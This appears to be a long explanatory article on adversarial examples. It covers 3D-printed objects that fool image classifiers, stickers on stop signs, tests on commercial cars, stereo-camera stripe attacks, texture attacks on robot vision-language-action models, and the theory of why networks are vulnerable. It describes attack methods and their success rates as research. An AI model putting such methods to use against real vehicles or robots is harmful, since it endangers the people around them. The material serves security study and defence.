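All the experiments used a publicly available version of InceptionV3 that correctly classifies 78.0 percent of ImageNet test photographs. Athalye and colleagues began with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, drew a random target class for each, and tested every perturbed picture under 1,000 new random transformations. They then took digital models of ten objects, including a sofa, a taxi and a teddy bear, and computed textures for 20 random target classes per object. They tested each texture in 100 random poses, for a total of 200 textures. Finally,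 they printed a turtle and a baseball with the randomly chosen targets "rifle" and "espresso", respectively, and took 100 photographs of each object.

| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated textures | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

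InceptionV3 classified every photograph of the unperturbed prints correctly, so the perturbation caused the errors on the prints. The researchers counted any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct. In the other two tests, the classifier got only about 70 percent of the unperturbed pictures and renderings right, so the transformations alone caused some errors. But it chose the target class for only about 0.01 percent of these images, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the first column.

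Success varied widely between simulated textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. In an October 2017 draft that covered only 100 textures, Athalye and colleagues reported that the worst texture produced its target class in none of the sampled poses and the best in all of them. The difference between the turtle and the baseball is therefore unsurprising, and a third print might have done better or worse than either.

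The 82 percent is also not the probability that the turtle would be classified as a rifle from an arbitrary camera position. The researchers took the photographs by walking around the turtle and moving it up and down, which they noted was not random sampling. The photographs follow no stated operational profile, as described in the first section. They show that the attack works from many directions, whereas single-view perturbations had not.

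Many of the classifier's other wrong answers for the turtle were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". Similarly, it often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". A security system that raised an alarm for any gun would have done so for more than 82 of the 100 turtle photographs. A texture that raises the rifle score apparently also raises the scores of things that look like rifles or appear with them, so even a partly failed attack tends to move the answer toward the target.

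InceptionV3 is deterministic, so the turtle's label changed between photographs only because each photograph was a different input.

### Where popular accounts went wrong

People often retell the result as if the classifier saw a rifle from every angle. The researchers encouraged this by describing the objects as adversarial "from every viewpoint" in their October 2017 draft, a few pages before the table with the 82 percent figure. LabSix used nearly the same words in its post, and Boing Boing's *Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle* (2017) repeated them. Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* credited the method with nearly 100 percent accuracy on the printed models, which is too high for the turtle and much too high for the baseball. The researchers worded the claim more carefully in the text of the 2018 paper, but still wrote "at every viewpoint" in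 the caption to its first picture.

The turtle was a printed object, which was new because researchers had been altering photographs for years. Vanian (2017), in *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, instead described an algorithm that subtly modified a photo of a turtle. The change was not necessarily subtle either. Athalye and colleagues wrote that many of their examples looked the same as the originals but that others had noticeable perturbations. They required only that a person could still clearly recognize the object, and they expected that a more accurate printer would have allowed smaller changes.

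The turtle experiment tested InceptionV3, a Google research network from 2015, rather than a Google product. The network's weights are public, and EOT used them to compute its gradients. A team of MIT students separately attacked Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. Morris (2017) reported in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* that they got the service to label a picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter. This attack changed only the pixels of a digital image.

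InceptionV3 also has no "don't know" option. It has to choose one of 1,000 classes, even for a strangely coloured plastic turtle that resembles none of its training photographs. A system that could decline to answer might have rejected some of the pictures. But the missing option doesn't explain the errors by itself, since the same classifier labelled the unperturbed plastic turtle correctly. It also doesn't explain why the wrong label was usually the target class the researchers had drawn. Athalye told Digital Trends that the classifier both missed the correct label and put the objects in a chosen class.

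### The same method on other networks

A pattern computed for one network may not work on another. Singh's reproduction project, *Synthesizing robust adversarial examples*, has the same title as the paper and, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, dates from November 2017 to April 2018. Singh photographed the actual turtle at a conference and ran the pictures through six networks, none of which classified it as a rifle. The labels reported for one photograph were "pencil sharpener", "comic book", "table lamp", "bucket", "mask" and, from the network VGG16, "turtle" with 3.6 percent confidence.

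Singh took the five wrong answers out of six as a sign that the turtle is robust, but a fault in the test is a simpler explanation. One network gave "comic book" with 100 percent confidence for both the turtle and a perturbed cat, which can happen when software scales the pixel values incorrectly. Singh reported no result for an unperturbed turtle, so we can't tell how many of the errors the perturbation caused. According to Singh, the photographs were also outside the range of camera distances that the attack was built for. The test is still weak evidence against the idea that neural networks in general classify the turtle as a rifle.

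No one seems to have published a careful test of the original turtle on current models. The digital pictures in *Laundering AI Authority* transferred to several commercial models of 2026, but unlike the turtle, a file uploaded to a chatbot doesn't have to keep working when the viewpoint changes.

The method works on much newer systems when the attacker optimizes against them directly. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The attack changes the colours of the object the robot is meant to handle. It has to keep working for longer than the turtle attack did, because even a simple task takes hundreds of frames, and an error in one frame may do no harm if the robot recovers in the next.

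The standard robot simulator provides no gradient with respect to an object's colours, so Chen and colleagues drew the object in a second program that does, and pasted it into the simulator's picture with matching position and lighting. The search gave more weight to frames in which the scene changed quickly, for example when the gripper closes on the object, since errors there are more likely to ruin the task. As with the turtle, it averaged over different views. In the worst of several sets of tasks, the robots failed 96.7 percent of the time. Simple colour changes and random noise caused far fewer failures. The researchers also confirmed the effect on a real robot.

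### Stickers on stop signs

At about the same time as the turtle work, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described black and white stickers that caused a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The search for the sticker pattern resembles EOT, but it averages over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because simulations may miss physical effects. It also restricts the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign and penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce.

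The stickers are easy to see. Eykholt and colleagues argued that a camera would not pick up a very faint perturbation from a distance, so they made the stickers look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. The stickered sign is still an adversarial example, because a person would read it as "stop".

In stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labeled it "speed limit 45" every time, with confidence between 37 and 79 percent. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of those frames, so the safeguard Lu and colleagues had proposed, a majority vote over frames, would have returned the wrong answer.

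The sign classifier was an easy target, however. It was a small network that distinguished 17 kinds of sign with 91 percent accuracy, and the attackers had full access to it. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. With roughly random crops, the rate of "speed limit 45" answers fell to 70 percent, although 90 percent of answers were still wrong. But the group also fooled a larger network, InceptionV3, which had also misclassified the turtle. A single sticker on a microwave oven led it to answer "phone" in nine out of ten photographs.

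In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of these signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers argued that a classifier for closely cropped signs is needed only as part of a detector, and that detectors are harder to fool. Cropping and resizing a sign removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are imprecise, so the position of the perturbation within the box keeps shifting slightly.

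Eykholt and colleagues had not computed the stickers for either detector, so this was partly a test of transfer. Lu and colleagues accepted that detectors might not be immune, but wrote that there was no evidence of any physical pattern that could fool one. Two months later, three of the four researchers reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) that they had fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their stickers worked on YOLO.

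### Traffic signs in commercial cars

Someone attacking a real car usually has no access to the network's weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack used altered speed-limit signs, which consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions. The paper did not determine how common this weakness was.

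Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed-limit signs (one did both). The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They computed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars.

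That made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, and the researchers tried each one three times. Two combinations succeeded every time, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between academic models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. Results on academic models were a poor guide to which attack would work on which car. One success used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had the lowest originally reported transfer rate of the three attacks, 18.9 percent. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car.

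Three runs per combination can't show that an attack never works. An attack with a 63 percent chance of success would fail three times in a row about 5 percent of the time. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. But 28 complete failures out of 30 would be very unlikely if the attacks usually worked on cars like these.

This may be partly because cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. Because a single detection is enough for such a car to store a sign, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to report a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once.

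Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time would defeat all 20 with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10 percent of the time would succeed at least once with a probability of about 88 percent. Consecutive video frames look alike, so the chances aren't independent and the gap is usually smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks this way, some with reported success rates of 50 to 90 percent dropped to 6.6 percent or less, even though the attacker had full access to the network.

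Storing signs can't be the whole explanation. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably matter too, but manufacturers keep their systems closed, so outsiders can't easily check.

A car that stores the signs it detects can display different results for two identical camera frames, because the display also depends on earlier frames. The system may still be deterministic, but its input is the whole sequence of frames since it started. Testing the network on single pictures is therefore a poor way to estimate how often the system will miss a sign.

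### Stripes and stereo cameras

Recent physical attacks also target how vehicles measure distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If the lenses are B metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the object shifts by d pixels, then its distance is f × B / d metres. To find d, the software looks for the shift at which the two images match best.

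Repeated patterns make the best match ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if a pattern repeats every s pixels, a shift of d fits about as well as d + s, d + 2s and so on. Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, the distance B between the cameras is 0.12 metres and a striped surface is 10 metres away. The correct shift is 1,000 × 0.12 / 10 = 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8, 16 and 20 pixels match almost equally well, which correspond to distances of 15, 7.5 and 6 metres.

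In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* reported that this weakness affects many sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that the problem can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same kind of pattern.

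Some repeated patterns fail. In *DepthVanish*, a simple one on a small patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, so the attack needed a more carefully designed arrangement. The Florida researchers found that a small pattern can work if an attacker places it well. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) took an approach closer to the turtle's, optimizing a camouflage texture for a whole vehicle to mislead stereo cameras from many viewpoints. In tests with a full driving system, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

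The stripes cause a different kind of failure from the turtle. They are plainly visible, can be designed without computing a gradient, and also mislead conventional matching algorithms that contain no neural network. More training pictures would not make the two images less ambiguous. Rampazzi's team instead changed the conventional software to recognize repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns.

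Having two lenses doesn't protect against changes to the camera itself either. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. The scene and the camera's position stayed the same, but the camera now reported a solid surface much closer than anything actually there.

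## Classifiers that withstand random noise but not a chosen perturbation

One way to test a classifier's stability is to add random noise to its input images and count the errors. Many networks do very well on this test, but much smaller changes chosen by an attacker can make them misclassify images.

In 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, chosen perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made one small network misclassify every MNIST training digit. Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number from a bell curve to each pixel, caused no errors at a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen perturbations, it caused errors on only 5 percent of the digits. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51 percent.

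Random changes to an image tend to miss a large region of errors behind a flat boundary, even when that boundary is very close to the image. They would also almost always miss small pockets of error, which is how Szegedy and colleagues explained why classifiers withstand random noise but not a chosen perturbation.

### How close a flat boundary can be

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value moves the image by a random vector z. Whether the classifier's output changes depends only on how far z moves the image directly towards the boundary. This distance is u·z, where u is the unit vector in that direction. It is a weighted sum of the noise values, so it is also Gaussian. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so its standard deviation is σ regardless of the number of input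 values.

The noise changes the answer when u·z is greater than d. The error rate μ is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) compares this distance with the length of the noise vector. The squares of n noise values add up to about nσ², so a typical noise vector has length σ√n. The table gives both quantities for σ = 0.1.

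| Number of input values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to boundary if noise causes 1% errors | Distance if noise causes one error in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 image) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 150,528 (colour image, 224 by 224) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

With three input values, a typical noise vector is too short to reach a boundary 0.23 away, even when it points straight at the boundary. With 150,528 values, the vector is about 167 times as long as that distance but still crosses the boundary only once in a hundred tries. Nearly all of its length runs parallel to the boundary because of the same cancellation that made random signs much weaker than chosen ones in the linear score calculation.

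Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The noisy copies of the large image lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius 38.8 around the original. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. So a flat cut that removes even 1 percent of the surface must pass very near the centre, where the original image is.

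The last column of the table shows why passing a noise test does not rule out small adversarial perturbations. A network that makes one error per billion noisy copies would pass any practical noise test, but if its boundary is flat, a perturbation of length 0.60 still reaches it. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, that perturbation changes each by about 0.0015, less than half of one brightness level in an image file. Reducing the error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1 percent to one in a billion, moves the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.60.

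### Measurements on real networks

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that caused a 1 percent error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest deviations were in a network trained to resist attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

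In one example, an ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and a targeted attack found a poodle error at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class therefore gives little information about how close the others are.

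A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no curved boundary can keep errors further away than a flat one does at the same error rate. If any classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, where μ is less than half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same expression as for a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues found that the five networks they measured were already close to this limit.

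The theorem is about the noisy copies, however, and the original image could be an exception. If a classifier's errors all lay at distances around σ√n from the original, noise would often cause errors but a small chosen perturbation would not. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks shows that a classifier can resist small chosen perturbations and still handle noise poorly. With noise of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinarily trained network. It had apparently learned to convert each pixel to black or white, which produces a boundary that is far from flat.

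### Two thousand random changes per image

Sutton and colleagues compared chosen and random perturbations more directly, image by image. Besides the CIFAR-10 experiment described in the first section, they trained networks on pairs of classes from Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and from a set of German traffic sign images. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs.

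For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient once and tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to an L2 length of 5. They recorded the shortest step that changed the answer, if any did. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the recorded step's length. The table gives results for test images, with medians over class pairs for the first three collections. The last three columns show how many of the vulnerable images changed class under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations.

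| Data | Vulnerable to the attack | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1.4% |

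The figures of around 40 percent include every image for which at least one of 2,000 random perturbations changed the answer. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 longest perturbations changed the answer, and for one aeroplane only 4 did. ImageNet photographs have about fifty times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images, and random perturbations changed the answer for far fewer of them, as the geometry predicts.

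The geometry does not predict the exact numbers, though. Sutton and colleagues proved that if a flat boundary lies at a distance ε, a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image crosses it with a probability of at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and δ = 10ε, that is about one in ten million. Two thousand tries should then succeed on at most one image in 5,000, but they succeeded on 40.6 percent of images. Curved boundaries could explain part of the difference. The attack also searched along only one line, so the nearest boundary may have been closer than the recorded step. If the boundary was half as far away as that step, about 0.3 percent of random perturbations would cross it, enough for several successes in 2,000 tries.

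Sutton and colleagues also wanted to explain how a classifier can be accurate, vulnerable and tolerant of noise all at once. They analysed two classes of points in n dimensions, each inside a ball of radius 1, with the centres of the balls 2ε apart. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. The main assumption is that neither class crowds into a small part of its ball. More exactly, its density is nowhere more than A times that of evenly spread points. They proved three bounds for a randomly drawn point:

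- The classifier gets it wrong with a probability of at most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
- It resists every perturbation of length up to δ with a probability of at most ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2), for δ between ε and 1 + ε.
- A random perturbation of length up to δ leads to a wrong answer with a probability of at most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

When n = 150,528, ε = 0.05 and the points are evenly spread, so that A = 1, the probability of an ordinary error is below 10⁻⁸⁰, and so is the probability that a point resists every perturbation of length 0.1. Yet random perturbations of length up to 2.5, 25 times as long, cause errors at most about twice in ten million tries. The centres of the balls are only 0.1 apart, but the points in each ball typically vary by only about 1/√n, or 0.0026, in the direction of the boundary. Nearly all of them are therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, so random noise rarely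 pushes them across it, but an attacker almost always can with a perturbation of length 0.1.

The researchers extended these results to other distributions and to gently curved boundaries. They also found that noise tests do work when the two classes are half-balls that touch along their flat faces. A typical point is then only about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random perturbation moves it towards or away from the boundary by an amount of the same order, so the error rate under noise does not fall to zero as n grows. A gap between the classes protects against noise, but it also prevents noise tests from revealing how close the boundary is.

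### Training on noise

Training on noisy images gave almost no protection against adversarial examples in a 2014 control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. They trained one maxout network on MNIST digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and another with a random amount between −ε and ε added to every pixel. Under the fast gradient sign method, the two networks misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent of the digits, compared with 89.4 percent for a network trained without noise. Random noise has on average no effect on a weighted sum of the inputs, so a noisy digit is often no harder to classify than the original.

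Sutton and colleagues repeated the test on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with noise of up to ±1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on unperturbed test images fell for every pair, by 5 to 21 percentage points. Among the images the networks still classified correctly, the share vulnerable to attack rose for five pairs and fell for four.

Ford and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to small perturbations. The two results are compatible because Ford and colleagues measured how far away the errors were, while Sutton and colleagues counted the images that an attack could defeat with a step of length up to 5. Noise training can push the boundary outwards and still leave it well within that range. According to the formula for a flat boundary, even a huge reduction in errors under noise moves the boundary only slightly, which may explain why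 the gain is small.

### Theorems on whether such points must exist

Several mathematicians have tried to prove that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin illustrate the idea with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The northern hemisphere is one class and the southern hemisphere is the other. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. Therefore, at most a fraction 1/√n of the points are more than n^(−1/4) above or below the equator. For n = 150,528, more than 99.7 percent of the points are within 0.051 of the equator's level, so a small move across the equator changes even a perfect classifier's answer.

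But a point that crosses the equator does change class, so the new answer is right and the point is not an adversarial example. A panda image with an imperceptible change, by contrast, still shows a panda. Theorems that cover perfect classifiers avoid this problem only if they assume that small changes do not change the true class.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives a much more general theorem. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats an image as a point in a cube, with every input value between 0 and 1. It covers any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube's volume to the class in question. If U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or can be given a different label by a perturbation of L2 length at most ε, with a probability of at least

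1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3 percent. In an image with 150,528 values, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by an average of 0.0026, about two-thirds of a brightness level.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that images are spread evenly over the cube, and nearly all such images would look like coloured static. If a class instead uses only half of the range of each input value, its density U is 2 to the power of 150,528. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182, an average change of almost half the full brightness range.

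Real images are concentrated in this way. The small regions that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured for real image classes shrink exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these classes. It therefore cannot explain why attacks become easier at higher resolutions.

Other theorems make narrower assumptions about the data. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied points on two concentric spheres and showed that any classifier with a small but constant error rate has errors at an average distance of about 1/√n. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) covered any classifier, but only for images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian random numbers. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić instead fixed the size of the neural network and, for each size, constructed well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is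 unstable. A larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same classes.

A further group of theorems makes almost no assumptions about the data but requires networks with random weights. The results described earlier covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended them in February 2026 to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture. They considered a network with two possible answers, determined by whether its score is positive or negative. A simplified version of their proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

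1. The score at the original input is at most a away from zero.
2. The gradient there has length at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance of 2a/C can change the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This exceeds a, so the score changes sign and the answer flips.

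The full theorem shows that a single gradient step flips the output with a probability of at least 95 percent. The length of the step does not grow with the number of input values, n, so for typical inputs it is only about 1/√n of the input's length. No attack could do much better in general, because a random linear classifier already requires a perturbation of about that size.

The "most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights. The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for ReLU networks. The theorem makes adversarial examples in trained convolutional networks less surprising, but it doesn't prove that training must preserve them.

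### The reply from human vision

People recognise photographs despite small changes, which suggests, contrary to some theoretical results, that robust classification of photographs is possible. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input values grows. This condition is not sufficient on its own, but a robust classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart relative to how concentrated they are.

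The measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fit the necessary condition, so the general inevitability theorems do not rule out a robust classifier of photographs, though training may not be able to find one. Human vision is weaker evidence than it might seem, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and run the same attacks on it.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) supports the view that many of these errors are avoidable. The researchers trained networks on almost unlimited data from an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only perturbations that produced images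 the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90 percent, and most of the remaining ones were close to the boundary.

Training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect in this task, unlike in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. The noisy examples lay just outside the set of natural inputs, where the networks had made most of their obvious mistakes. The contrast suggests that how much noise training helps depends on the task and the amount of data.

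*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* calls the question in its title "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the size of the perturbation and how that size is measured. Nobody can yet calculate the limit for real photographs, because their exact distribution is unknown.

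## Why networks have adversarial examples, tested by training on wrong labels

High-dimensional geometry helps explain how a decision boundary can lie close to almost every image, but not why training puts it there. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks learn faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. An adversarial perturbation changes these patterns without visibly changing the picture. To test this, the researchers trained networks on images that nearly all appeared to have the wrong label, and the networks still learned to classify ordinary photographs.

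### Robust and non-robust features

In the paper, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. The definitions use two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. A feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over all images. This means that f tends to be higher for one class than for the other. A feature is robust if it stays useful when an attacker perturbs every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

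E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose furriness has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can lower y·f(x) by at most 0.1. Furriness is robust, because its usefulness under attack is still 0.7. If a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, its usefulness under attack is −0.2, so it indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on unchanged images, so the network learns to use the texture as well as furriness.

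### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues needed training images in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They made and used them as follows:

1. They trained a network, ResNet-50, on ordinary images with correct labels.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation towards that class.
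3. They replaced the image's label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on only the perturbed images and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on unchanged test images with correct labels.

A cat relabeled "deer" still looks like a cat. The L2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly.

The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, they drew each target at random from all the classes, so what a person sees in the picture barely helps predict its new label. In the other, they used the next class in a fixed list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". What a person sees then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would label ordinary cats as deer and get nearly every test image wrong.

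They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the accuracy on unchanged test images.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

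Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to compare with guessing because 118 of the 203 original classes are dog breeds.

The perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unchanged photographs of the target class. If they had exploited only quirks in the first network's weights, the second network would have learned patterns that don't help classify ordinary photographs, and its accuracy on them would have been close to chance.

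The next-class version also shows which kind of pattern the new network learned more. On unchanged CIFAR-10 test images, it gave the correct class 43.7 percent of the time and the next class only 16.2 percent. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a network trained to resist attacks, which makes little use of non-robust features. A new network trained on the resulting images gave the correct class only 5.8 percent of the time and the next class 65.5 percent, so it had learned the rule a person would have noticed.

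Other researchers have reproduced the main result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4 percent with next-class targets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses random targets on five sets of small medical images. On one set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11 percent, the new network reached 59.2 percent accuracy, averaged equally over the classes.

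Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered each of a set of unrelated images until it produced the same response as a chosen training image in the last hidden layer of an attack-resistant network, then gave it that training image's label. A network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way classified 85.4 percent of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 21.9 percent under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained on the original images to zero. Changing only the data had made the network more robust, though less so than the attack-resistant network, which classified 70.9 percent correctly under the attack.

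### Why different networks make the same mistakes

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that changes those patterns will fool both. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues against treating adversarial examples as bugs, because different networks often assign an adversarial example to the same wrong class, whereas two hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug.

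Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on the next-class images made with ResNet-50. The kinds that then classified ordinary test images most accurately were also the kinds that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when the networks were trained normally. One would expect this link if transfer depends on shared features, though five kinds of network are a small sample.

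### Leaked features and mislabelled photographs

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, together with replies. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), identified a weakness in the random-target version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature averages zero both among images labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog". After the perturbations, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, so a network could learn the robust feature from this small difference. Goh calculated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 percent.

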